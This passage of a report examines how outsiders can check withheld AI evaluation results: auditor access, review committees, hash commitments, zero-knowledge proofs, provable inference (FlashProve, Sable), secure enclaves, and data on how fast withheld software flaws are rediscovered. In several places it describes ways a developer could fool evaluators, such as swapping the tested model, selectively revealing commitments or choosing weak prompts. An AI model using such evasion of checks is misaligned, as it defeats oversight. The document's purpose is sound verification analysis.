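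Their alternative is to let auditors see much more than the public does. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors, potential buyers and firms that test their computer security, because the recipients agree to keep them confidential. An AI company could let a few auditors read its most sensitive documents on its premises. The company's board, and sometimes a regulator, would get the full report, and the public would get a summary or a redacted version.

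A company with no right to redact could refuse to give evaluators access, and the public would then lose the findings as well as the evidence. METR's November assessment left out much of the evidence, but without the agreement readers would not have had METR's estimate at all.

This argument supports only the narrow redaction right that Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend. An auditor who also lets the company remove unfavourable conclusions loses much of the value of the access.

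Cotra disagrees with Brundage and colleagues mainly about how far outsiders can rely on an expert's verdict. AI auditors often lack the established rules that financial auditors can check accounts against, so secrecy is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting, even if the auditor is completely independent.

### Would a review committee decide better?

Making a decider justify each decision to someone else can reduce its conflict of interest. In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University proposed that a committee review every decision in AI safety research to withhold material as an information hazard. The committee would include the lead researcher, a safety reviewer from outside the study and at least one outside expert in the subject.

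| Part of the procedure | Navaie's rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Outside members | A company's safety team can replace the subject expert when the knowledge is proprietary, but important safety claims need a named outside reviewer | The company's own people could outnumber the outsiders |
| Written criteria | The committee records who could misuse the material, how likely and serious the harm is, whether precautions would reduce it, how much to disclose and when to reconsider | No criteria for weighing commercial secrets |
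| Public log | Lists the kinds of material withheld, the level of disclosure, the review date and the members who signed | A description could itself hint at the hazard |
| Expiry | A date or condition for considering wider release | The committee can renew the restriction |
| Appeal | Anyone can challenge the restriction, the choice of members or a missed review date, and a second committee then decides | Up to half of the second committee may have made the first decision |

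For claims that a company uses to justify releasing a model, Navaie wants a permanent body with recorded minutes, like the boards that approve medical research on people.

The written criteria may be the most useful part. A company that called a trade secret an information hazard would have to explain who could misuse it to cause harm, and would probably struggle to do so. But most of the redactions METR examined in March 2026 were commercial. Navaie's levels of disclosure also cover commercial secrets, so a company could relabel a passage as commercial and avoid the hardest questions.

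The committee might also withhold too much. If someone misused a result it had released, journalists could find the members' names in the log, but few people would know enough to complain if it wrongly kept a result secret. A fixed release date would help more than a date for reconsideration, because the members would have to justify each delay past that release date.

Any committee would also be too slow to consider each of the thousands of software flaws that Anthropic has reported, so ordinary disclosure deadlines would still have to cover those. The committee would suit decisions about whole evaluations, which are rarer and harder to reverse.

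The evidence for the proposal is thin so far. Navaie tested a related scoring system on eight published papers, and a second person checked the scores for three of them. This shows that two people can apply the system fairly consistently, but not whether a committee would make better decisions about secrecy. Navaie acknowledges that the wider proposal still needs proper trials.

### Who would appoint and pay the committee?

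Navaie's procedure does not specify who appoints or pays the members. If the company does both, it can choose people who rarely object. The energy company Enron had a similar arrangement with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which earned about $25 million for auditing Enron in 2000 and another $27 million for other work. Andersen approved accounts that concealed huge debts, and Enron collapsed in 2001.

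Other sponsors have conflicts of interest too. A government might want to keep a software flaw secret so its spies can use it, or to avoid publicity about a national security failure. Donors could pay, but some of the largest donors to AI safety work were early investors in Anthropic. Evaluators have the expertise, but they need the companies to keep giving them access.

Navaie recognises that a company adopting the rules alone would take on burdens that its rivals avoid. He suggests that journals, funders or regulators could require the rules. Journals and funders have little influence over an AI company that pays for its own tests and publishes the results on its own website, so regulation is the most realistic option for these companies.

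Congress responded to Enron by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors. Fees from listed companies and brokers fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI auditors, along with limits on people moving between audit firms and AI companies. Such a body could also appoint the members of a committee on withheld results and pay them from a fee on all large developers.

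Such arrangements made a difference in an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. Esther Duflo and her colleagues (2013) instead assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories also polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

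A pollution measurement is easier to recheck than a judgement about an information hazard. The NSABB's members did not work for the journals or the laboratories, yet they still split over Fouchier's paper. Independent appointment can stop a company from choosing its own judges, but the judges may still disagree, so a committee should publish its votes and as much of the minority's reasoning as it safely can.

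## How outsiders can check a result they cannot see

Even when a committee publishes its votes, readers have to rely on its judgement of documents they cannot read. To reduce that reliance, a trusted person can read the documents on the public's behalf, or a company can use cryptography or special hardware to establish a narrow fact about them without revealing them.

### A trusted reader

The simplest method is to let an outsider read the unredacted documents and publish an opinion on them, as METR does at Anthropic.

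The public has to trust that the reader is competent and honest, and the reader has to trust that the company handed over what mattered. For example, METR learned of the problems with Anthropic's side-task experiment from Anthropic itself.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much an audit establishes. At higher levels, auditors take less of the company's information on trust and examine the whole organisation, while lower-level audits support conclusions mainly about a particular system.

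Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which matches best practice as of January 2026, as a starting point for all developers of advanced AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's statements. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, so a company determined to deceive its auditors might still succeed.

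METR's work inside Anthropic in autumn 2026 looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1, because METR interviewed staff and studied internal data. But METR concentrated on how fast research was speeding up, while AAL-2 calls for a broader look at the company's risks.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire when those conditions change. Otherwise a company could keep citing a favourable audit after replacing the model.

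Charnock and colleagues mention practical arrangements familiar from other industries, such as on-site reading rooms, escorts and temporary accounts that expire automatically. These take staff time and don't remove every risk to the company. For example, an evaluator who works for several developers may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

### Repeating the test with private questions

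An outside group can also run its own test. The company gives the evaluators access to the model, and they produce a second score using questions the company has never seen. If the questions really are private, contamination can't explain that score.

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators keep access to the same version of a model even after the company replaces it. Other people can then repeat the test and catch a company that reports only its best runs.

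Two scores that agree are better evidence than one, but both tests may have the same weakness. If both use multiple-choice questions about biology, neither shows whether the model can help someone whose experiment has just failed. A low score may also reflect poor access. Evaluators who can test only the public product face safeguards that hide what the model can do, and limits on the number of requests may leave them with too few answers for a reliable result. Evaluators also often have little time. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

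The questions may not stay private either. When the model runs on the company's servers, the company could record every question. The evaluators also cannot easily tell whether the model they tested is the one that customers use.

### Committing to a text without showing it

A cryptographic commitment lets readers check later that nobody altered a withheld document. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to recover the text from the string or to find two texts that share a string.

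Anthropic uses a hash function called SHA-3-512 for the software flaws that its models find. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the procedure:

1. Anthropic records the finding in a standard format. The record includes the project, the location of the bug, a description, the steps to reproduce it, severity ratings and a hash of the demonstration exploit.
2. It computes the hash of the whole record and publishes that hash with a date.
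3. When the disclosure window closes, it publishes the record.
4. Anyone can compute the hash of the published record and compare it with the earlier one.

If the record's hash matches the published one, Anthropic has not changed the record since it published the hash. The ledger held 7,349 of these hashes on 2 November 2026. Its dates are weaker evidence than the hashes because they come from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic notes that a date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. To prove when a hash appeared, an outsider needs an independent copy of the ledger, such as one in a web archive.

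A hash can also reveal a short secret. Suppose a company commits to a test score, a whole number from 0 to 100, by publishing the hash of "73". Anyone with a laptop can compute the hashes of all 101 possible scores in a fraction of a second and see which one matches.

To prevent this, the company adds a salt, a long random string, and hashes the score and the salt together. If the salt has 256 random bits, an attacker has to try up to 2^256 salts for each possible score, which no computer can do. When the company reveals the score, it also publishes the salt so that readers can repeat the calculation.

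Anthropic does not list a salt among the contents of each record. The records are probably safe anyway, because someone who guessed the bug would have to reproduce Anthropic's description, timestamps and identifier exactly. A company that committed only to the words "high risk" or "low risk" would need a salt.

A matching hash doesn't show that the text is true, because a company can commit to an invented score as easily as to a real one. It could also publish 101 hashes, one for each whole-number score from 0 to 100 and each with its own salt, then reveal only the most convenient score. That score would seem to have been fixed in advance, although the company chose it afterwards. Two hashes are enough if the question is only whether a model is dangerous.

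Evaluators can prevent selective disclosure by stating beforehand how many commitments there are and what each is about, then revealing all of them. Anthropic's ledger does this only partly. The company never removes a hash, so if it withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry stays in the list, crossed out. Readers can count these entries but can't see what they contained. This matters little for software bugs, because a maintainer can confirm whether a bug is real, but no maintainer can confirm a score from a private evaluation.

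Commitments would therefore be most useful before a test. A company could commit to its questions, its grading rules and the score that would worry it, then reveal the rules and that score along with the result. Readers would know that it hadn't moved the threshold after seeing the scores. A company could also publish a salted hash of each passage it redacts from an evaluator's report. If the evaluator had confirmed the hashes, a parliamentary committee that later received a confidential copy could check that the passages were the ones the evaluator had read.

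### Google's proof about a secret circuit

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment. It shows that a secret has a certain property without revealing the secret.

In March 2026 Google's Quantum AI group published new estimates of what a quantum computer would need to break elliptic-curve cryptography, which protects Bitcoin and much else. The group withheld its circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would carry out. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets others verify the group's claims without seeing the details of the attack. Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, calls the proof a compromise that gave defenders the information they needed for planning, though he and his colleagues did not expect it to "survive the year".

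The proof concerns one building block of the attack, a calculation called point addition on the curve that Bitcoin uses. According to Symbolic Software (2026), Google proved that it had a circuit of the claimed size that gave correct answers on 9,024 sampled inputs. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how the checking worked:

1. A public program read the secret circuit. It counted the operations and the qubits, which are a quantum computer's units of memory.
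2. The program generated the 9,024 inputs by a fixed pseudo-random method, so Google could not simply pick easy ones.
3. It simulated the circuit on each input and compared the answer with the correct one. An ordinary computer can do this for the type of circuit that Google used.
4. If every answer was correct and the counts were within stated limits, the program finished and published the limits. A separate cryptographic system produced a proof that the program had run properly.

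Readers learned that one circuit needed at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, which are hard to carry out on real quantum hardware. Another needed 1,425 qubits but only 2.1 million Toffoli gates. Readers learned nothing else about how the circuits work.

Testing a sample can miss rare failures. A circuit that failed on 1% of inputs would have a 0.99^9,024 chance of passing all 9,024 tests, or about 4 in 10^40. At a failure rate of 0.1%, the chance rises to about 1 in 8,000, and a dishonest prover could keep adjusting the circuit until a version passed. An error rate that low would hardly matter, because the attack can tolerate rare failures.

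The more important assumptions lie outside the proof. Google concluded that an early quantum computer could break a key in as little as nine minutes. That figure also depends on how many times the attack repeats the point addition and on how fast and reliable future hardware is, so a reader can accept the proof and still doubt the estimate.

Readers also have to trust the checking program. In April 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits exploited bugs in it to make a false proof of an even better circuit. The false proof passed Google's check until Google fixed the program. Google's scientific claims were unaffected, and the firm could find the bugs only because Google had published the program.

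Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers, proof systems and cryptographers. That can still be an improvement, because anyone with the skill can inspect a public program, even though nobody outside Google could inspect the circuit. The firm also warns that a proof is no substitute for eventually publishing the details, which other researchers need to build on the method.

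### Why nobody can prove a claim about novices and pathogens this way

Google's method worked because a program could decide whether the circuit gave the right answers. A program can also check a secret software exploit by running the vulnerable software with the exploit as input and testing whether the attacker gains control. In 2023 researchers produced zero-knowledge proofs for several known bugs, including Heartbleed. An AI company could prove in the same way that it had a working exploit without publishing it. It would need a separate proof that its model wrote the exploit.

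To test the claim that a model helps novices make a pathogen, evaluators might recruit people with no laboratory training, give half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute. The result depends on who the participants are, what they do in the lab and how the graders judge their work, and no program can check any of that from a file.

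The company could commit to a table of the participants' scores and prove that the group with the model did better on average by a stated amount. It could not prove that the participants were novices, that the graders were fair or that nobody invented the table. Experts could accept every number and still disagree about whether success with a harmless substitute predicts success with a dangerous virus.

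Proving that a model lacks a dangerous capability is even harder than proving that it has one. A single correct and dangerous answer shows that the model can give it, but to prove that the model can't help at all, a company would have to rule out every prompt, every tool and every kind of further training. It can only prove what happened with the prompts it tried, and a company that wanted a low score could choose weak ones.

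Researchers have shown how to prove that a model with secret weights achieved a stated score on a public set of questions. If the questions are too dangerous to publish, the company can commit to them cryptographically without revealing them, but then someone trustworthy has to read them and confirm that they are a fair test.

### Proving which model gave an answer

A company could let evaluators test one model and then sell a different one, and the answers alone might not reveal the switch. Provable inference is meant to expose this, where "inference" means running a trained model to get an answer. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), an account published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proving which version of a model is running as technically tractable. It also describes such proof as useful to an auditor who needs to know whether earlier evaluation results still apply.

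On 2 November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several institutions including EPFL and MIT. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) explains that a provider first commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. The provider uses the weights, the prompt and the reply to compute a zero-knowledge proof, which links the reply to the commitment while keeping the weights secret.

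In *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, Pogorelec (2026) reports how much computing time FlashProve needs for Llama 4 Maverick, an open Meta model with 400 billion parameters. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. After that, one H100, an Nvidia AI chip, can process about 110 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Processing tokens this way takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as running the model normally.

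FlashProve is much faster than earlier methods. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) still described the best zero-knowledge methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that the only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's average rate, 1,000 tokens take about nine seconds.

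A test of 1,000 short questions would now be practical. If each question and answer filled FlashProve's limit of 1,024 tokens, one chip could produce all the proofs in about two and a half hours. They would take up 19 gigabytes, and an ordinary processor could check them in about five hours.

The proofs' limited coverage is a bigger problem than their cost. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, points out that FlashProve by default checks only one token, the model's top choice for what comes next. A provider can have every token of a reply checked, but by a looser standard. FlashProve also does not check sampling, the controlled randomness with which chatbots usually choose their words, and it cannot detect that a provider cut a reply short. The 1,024-token limit rules out checking the long runs in which an AI agent searches for software flaws.

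The model in the proof also differs from the one that a company would normally serve. To make the proof possible, FlashProve replaces the model's usual arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic. On two sets of test text, the converted model's top choice differed from that of the 16-bit version at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions. The converted model would probably keep a dangerous capability, but its exact score might change.

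Solberg has a competing system to promote, also called Sable, though he acknowledges FlashProve's advantages. The two make nearly opposite compromises:

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Hides the model's weights | Yes | No; repeated proofs would gradually leak them |
| Checks | One token by default | The whole reply, including sampling |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
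| Largest model tested | 400 billion parameters | About 32 billion parameters |
| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times ordinary inference | 41 to 50 times Solberg's own whole-number version |
| Size of one proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |

Sable costs about 6.4 cents for a request of 4,096 tokens, which is cheap enough for routine audits. But companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights secret, so they would need something like FlashProve. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) suggests lighter proofs that are faster but less certain. These could suit an auditor who checks many answers and only needs a good chance of catching a cheat.

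According to *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a commercial provider would need a proof that covers the arithmetic it really uses without revealing even how many layers the model has. The proof would show that the provider has a valid record of the computation, but not which chip carried it out. This limits one use Anthropic has in mind, letting regulators check that a company's chips run only approved models. A provider could supply a valid proof of the computation behind every answer it gave to customers while other chips in the same building ran unapproved models.

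FlashProve's own software needs checking too. Anthropic used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the method's main guarantees, but warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code might not match. Google's checking program failed because of a similar mismatch between a sound method and the code that implemented it.

### Running the test where neither side can look

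A secure enclave can keep the evaluators' questions private when a test runs on the company's servers. It is an area of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine, including the owner's software. The company sends in the model's weights and the evaluators send in their questions, both encrypted. A program that both sides have inspected runs the test and releases only what they agreed on, such as the total score. The chip also signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program.

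In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried this with Anthropic and the UK institute, using the small public model GPT-2 in place of a secret one. The method takes far less computing than a cryptographic proof. In published benchmarks of the H100's secure mode, language models ran less than 10% slower for typical requests. The organisational demands are greater. Charnock and colleagues note that everyone involved has to be online at the same time, and they expect these tools to need more work before evaluators can rely on them at scale.

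The guarantee also depends on the hardware. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that attestation is available now, but that the H100's declared protections exclude sophisticated physical attacks. This is a problem because the company under test often controls the machine. In October 2025 academic researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract secret keys from the secure modes of recent Intel and AMD processors. The evaluators could insist on a machine in someone else's building, but then the company would have to send its most valuable secret there.

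Even if the hardware works perfectly, the attestation doesn't show that the company loaded the same model it sells. To check this, the evaluators would need to compare the hash of the weights in the enclave with a commitment for the model on sale. They also need the transcripts as well as the total score, because signs of cheating, luck or misunderstanding appear only there. When the capability is dangerous, the transcripts are among the things the company least wants to release.

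## Does withholding slow the spread of a capability?

Trusted readers, commitments and secure enclaves are worth the trouble only if withholding a result delays somebody who would do harm. People often confuse three separate claims about that delay: that withholding slows down experts, who might find the result on their own; that it slows down novices, who need somebody to give it to them; and that defenders use the extra time. Withholding could delay novices for years and experts for a week, and neither delay helps if nobody fixes anything in the meantime.

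### A model of rediscovery

If other people rediscover a withheld result at a constant rate r, the chance that somebody finds it in a short period Δt is about rΔt, so the chance that it stays secret is about 1 − rΔt. The chance that it stays secret over n such periods is about (1 − rΔt)^n. As the periods get shorter, this approaches e^(−rt), where t is the total time.

The answer depends heavily on r, the yearly rate at which others rediscover a result. Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND study of secret software flaws, estimated that outsiders find about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. Solving e^(−r) = 1 − 0.057 gives a rate of about 0.059 a year, which makes the chance of rediscovery over 90 days about 1.4%. If other people instead found half of such flaws within six months, the rate would be about 1.39 a year, roughly 24 times higher, and the chance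 over 90 days would be about 29%. Nobody has measured this second rate, but it illustrates what might happen if many people had capable models and used them to search the same programs.

About 4,460 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported by November 2026 were still unfixed. Other people would find about 64 of those flaws in 90 days at the lower rate of 1.4%, and about 1,290 at the higher rate.

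The model leaves out leaks. If a result leaks at a rate q, the chance that it stays secret becomes e^(−(r+q)t). Suppose that 50 organisations know about a flaw and each has a 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year. Together they add about 0.25 to the yearly rate, more than four times RAND's figure for rediscovery. The chance that the secret gets out within 90 days then rises from 1.4% to about 7%. These leak figures are invented, but they show why managed access becomes riskier as more people are given access.

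An announcement can also raise r. After Anthropic announced that a model could find old flaws in operating systems, other teams knew the search was worth funding. A patch gives a much more specific clue, because it shows which lines of code were wrong.

Finally, the formula doesn't account for who lacks the information. It counts every day of secrecy as a success, even when an attacker already knows about the flaw and affected users don't know to protect themselves. Withholding the botulinum sequence likewise kept it from defenders.

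### How often two people find the same flaw

RAND's figure comes from more than 200 exploits that a private group collected between 2002 and 2016. Ablon and Bogart call the group BUSBY and do not identify it. They checked which of the underlying flaws had become public and how long that took, and found that more than half were still not publicly known.

The share of stockpiled flaws that outsiders had also found depended heavily on how often one checked the stockpile. The median was 0.87% with checks every 90 days and 5.76% with yearly checks, while the share over the whole 14 years was 40%. Ablon and Bogart also estimated that an exploit lasts 6.9 years on average before its flaw becomes public, although a quarter last less than 18 months.

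These two figures are hard to reconcile if the rate is constant. An average life of 6.9 years would mean that about 13.5% of the flaws become public each year, more than twice 5.7%. Part of the reason may be that a flaw's life also ends when its own finder publishes it, whereas the 5.7% counts only discovery by others. Anyone who cites either figure to justify secrecy should say whether they mean a flaw becoming public by any route or only its discovery by others.

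*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris), also from 2017, gave a higher estimate. It used records of reported flaws, mainly of high or critical severity, in the browsers Chrome and Firefox, the Android operating system and the encryption library OpenSSL. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two parties had independently reported it, which was true of 340 of the 2,679 flaws, or 12.7%.

Their first version had given higher figures. Schneier on Security's *Measuring Vulnerability Rediscovery* (2017) quotes an estimate that 15% to 20% of flaws are found at least twice within a year, and a suggestion that rediscovered NSA secrets might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. Soon afterwards, in *What You See Is What You Get* (2017), Herr and Schneier acknowledged that some of the supposed rediscoveries in Chrome were either duplicates generated by Google's testing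 software or several reports from one person. The revised paper removed them and dropped the NSA calculation.

Even after the correction, the two groups disagreed by a wide margin, especially about the first three months:

| Flaws | Rediscovery within a year | What a constant rate implies for 90 days | Rediscovery observed at about 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND's private stockpile | 5.7% | 1.4% | 0.87% |
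| Chrome | 10.8% | 2.8% | 9.5% |
| Android | 21.9% | 5.9% | 20.2% |

The studies measured different kinds of overlap. RAND compared a secret stockpile of exploits with flaws that later became public. The developers of those exploits may have looked for different flaws than other researchers did, and used different techniques. Herr and colleagues compared flaws that different people reported to the same vendors, often for a reward. An intelligence agency's best exploit is probably more like those in RAND's sample, while a bug that an AI model finds by reading popular open-source code may be more like those in the Chrome sample.

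Neither dataset is ideal. BUSBY chose to share its records, and a group might have been less willing to share if outsiders kept finding the same flaws. RAND did not publish the underlying data, so others can't repeat the analysis. Herr and colleagues published theirs, but it misses attackers who find a flaw and keep quiet. It also misses some honest finders. For example, two teams discovered Heartbleed within days of each other, yet OpenSSL's records credit only one. But some people try to cheat reward programmes by reporting the same flaw under several names, which would raise the count.

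The table also shows that the constant rate describes Chrome and Android poorly. More than 60% of rediscovery there took place within the first month. Some flaws may be much easier to find than others, so that other people find the easy ones quickly and the hard ones late or never. Data from Bugcrowd, which runs reward programmes, is consistent with this. Of its most severe flaws, 16.9% had more than one finder, compared with 28.1% in the next category down. But the early peak could also partly reflect missing reports, since people have little reason to report a flaw after the vendor publishes a fix.

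Vendors and finders debating the recent shortening of disclosure deadlines need to know when rediscoveries happen as well as how common they are. For Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder after one month and 9.5% after three. Publishing after 30 days instead of 90 would have prevented only about 2.6 percentage points of rediscovery, because most of it had already happened by then. At the constant rate in the second case above, the shorter deadline would have cut the chance of rediscovery from 29% to 11%.

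Both studies predate language models that can find flaws. Herr and colleagues noted that when a testing tool is widely available, malicious people are more likely to be using it too. Two people with the same AI model are an extreme case because their searches are hardly independent. This is a good reason to expect higher rediscovery rates now, but nobody seems to have published a current rate.

### Attacks before and after disclosure

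Keeping quiet about a flaw that someone else has already found may hide it only from its victims. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, looked for such cases in data from 11 million computers that used Symantec's security software. They identified malicious files that exploited publicly known flaws, then searched older download records to see when those files had first appeared. If a file had appeared before the flaw it exploited became public, they had found a zero-day attack.

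Researchers studying 11 million computers found 18 flaws that had been used in zero-day attacks, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to such attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaws were disclosed, and one lasted two and a half years. Fifteen of the flaws were each used against fewer than 1,000 computers, although the Conficker worm infected about 370,000 in over two months without being detected.

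After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. The number of different malicious files exploiting a flaw also grew, by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Bilge and Dumitras thought some of these were repackaged copies of the same exploit, but most of the increase came from other criminals reusing an attack that worked.

This study is some of the best evidence that secrecy affects experts and imitators differently. A few skilled groups exploited the flaws for months while no one else knew about them, and many more attackers joined in after publication. That doesn't mean the flaws should have stayed secret, because the earlier victims had no patch or warning, and no antivirus program could recognise the attacks by their signatures before disclosure. The study also can't show what would have happened if a well-meaning finder had known about a flaw and waited, because in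 most cases nobody can tell when the vendor first learned of it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found a similar pattern with a different method. Flaws that were secret, or public but unpatched, attracted fewer attacks on average than patched flaws. When a vendor patched a previously unknown flaw, attacks spiked and then gradually declined. Patching a flaw that was already public reduced attacks. One plausible explanation is that the patch itself reveals the flaw, which suggests that a finder can't prevent the spike by withholding the write-up if the vendor still publishes a fix.

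In *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the security firm Mandiant estimated that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws a mean of about seven days before the patch was released. The mean was 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

The mean can be negative even if attackers usually strike after the patch, because long-running secret attacks pull it down. For example, if attackers exploit nine flaws 20 days after the patch and a tenth 250 days before it, the mean is also minus seven days.

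VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 2026* (2026) reports that the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used on or before the day the CVE entry was published rose from 23.6% in 2024 to about 29% in 2025. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports that it fell to 23.4% in the first half of 2026. Over the same period, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. So attackers were exploiting flaws by the day of publication somewhat less often, but were quicker to exploit published ones.

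So for about a quarter of the flaws, any secrecy had failed before the public heard of them. For the rest, users typically had weeks to install a fix. These percentages cover only flaws known to have been exploited. VulnCheck counted 495 new flaws of this kind in six months, equal to 1.4% of the CVEs published.

### Have attackers caught up with AI-found flaws?

So far there is little sign of attackers using withheld AI findings. One might expect to see more if the findings were spreading quickly. Of more than 23,000 findings that Anthropic had reported from Project Glasswing by mid-2026, 126 had become published CVEs, and VulnCheck could confirm attacks on only one. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) covers AI tools more generally and reports evidence of attacks on 14 of 1,061 published flaws (1.3%).

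Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who had criticised Anthropic's overdue disclosures, concluded that advanced models had so far helped defenders more than attackers. He may be right, but the numbers are weak evidence that secrecy worked. The exploitation rate for AI-found flaws is close to the 1.4% for flaws in general, so most of them might have gone unexploited even if they had been made public immediately. The count also includes only flaws with published CVEs. Thousands of Glasswing findings had none, and if a criminal were exploiting one of those, it would not appear among the 126.

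Attackers don't need to rediscover the particular bugs Anthropic found. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), of Google's threat intelligence group, tracked 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The attackers had found or bought these flaws while defenders were unaware of them, mostly before models like Mythos Preview existed.

Attackers have also begun to use AI to develop exploits. According to Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, the company has identified an attacker who planned to use a zero-day exploit that Google believes AI helped to develop. Google thinks its intervention may have prevented a large attack. This case doesn't show how common such use is, but it does show that the general capability had reached at least one attacker, whatever AI companies had withheld about individual flaws.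 In its review of attacks in 2025, Mandiant still attributed the vast majority of successful intrusions to ordinary human and technical failures.

### GPT-2 and its copies

OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in February 2019 is the closest thing to a completed trial of withholding an AI capability. The company published a paper describing the method and released the smallest of four versions of the model. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter version in November. It did not release the training data.

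Experts soon began to rebuild GPT-2. In June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, announced that he had trained a model of the same size. He had planned to publish it but changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. His copy was also weaker than the original. In August two young researchers from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a full-sized copy. They had reconstructed the training data from public web pages and used about $50,000 of cloud computing.

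Withholding the model therefore delayed capable researchers by about six months. People who could not have trained it were delayed just as long, because after August they could download the copy. A novice's delay ends as soon as one expert publishes, so it depends on the least cautious person able to do the work. Leahy's restraint did not help once someone else had published a copy.

OpenAI used the time to give outside researchers early access, so they could study how convincing the text was and how extremists might use it. It also built a detector that recognised text from the full model about 95% of the time, but didn't think this was accurate enough to rely on alone. By November there was no strong evidence of misuse. The staged release may have prevented some, or the model may never have been very dangerous. Nobody released a comparable model all at once under the same conditions, so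 we can't tell which explanation is right.

GPT-2 is also an imperfect precedent for evaluation results. OpenAI withheld the finished model but published the method for building it. A company that redacts an evaluation often sells access to the model while hiding what testers got it to do. A customer who gets past the safeguards may be able to reproduce the withheld result for the price of the computing time.

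### Reproducing the Mythos findings

Within days of the Mythos Preview announcement in April 2026, the security company AISLE tried to reproduce some of Mythos Preview's published findings with smaller and cheaper models. It gave them the code that contained the flaws and asked them to analyse it. All eight models, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time, spotted a FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had featured. A small open model also worked out most of the 27-year-old OpenBSD bug.

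This result is useful but narrow. AISLE gave the models the relevant code, whereas Mythos Preview had to find it in a whole operating system, which is a large part of the work. A model can also do well on such a test by calling nearly everything vulnerable, so its false alarms matter as much as its successes. Recognising a flaw is also easier than writing an exploit for it. AISLE sells its own system for finding flaws, so it has an interest in showing that the surrounding system matters more than access to one company's model.

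The experiment strengthens the case for Anthropic's practice of withholding project names. If a small model can recognise a flaw once somebody has isolated the code, then naming the affected file or function reveals much more than it used to. Even a vague description that would have sent a human expert on a long search may now be enough for someone willing to run a cheap model on every function in a project.

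Competing developers caught up quickly on the general capability. At the end of April, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview on its hardest cyber tasks. OpenAI must have been building that model long before Anthropic's announcement, so Anthropic's decisions about what to publish could hardly have affected when OpenAI caught up. Full secrecy would also have left defenders with less warning.

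Open-weight models matter more for novices, because anyone can download them and remove the safeguards. Estimates of how far they trail the best closed models vary. Epoch AI put the gap at about a year in late 2024 and at about three months on average in October 2025. In May 2026 the US institute CAISI judged that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese open-weight model, was about eight months behind the frontier. The estimates depend partly on the choice of tests, since a model can match its rivals on familiar public benchmarks but do worse on questions it has never seen.

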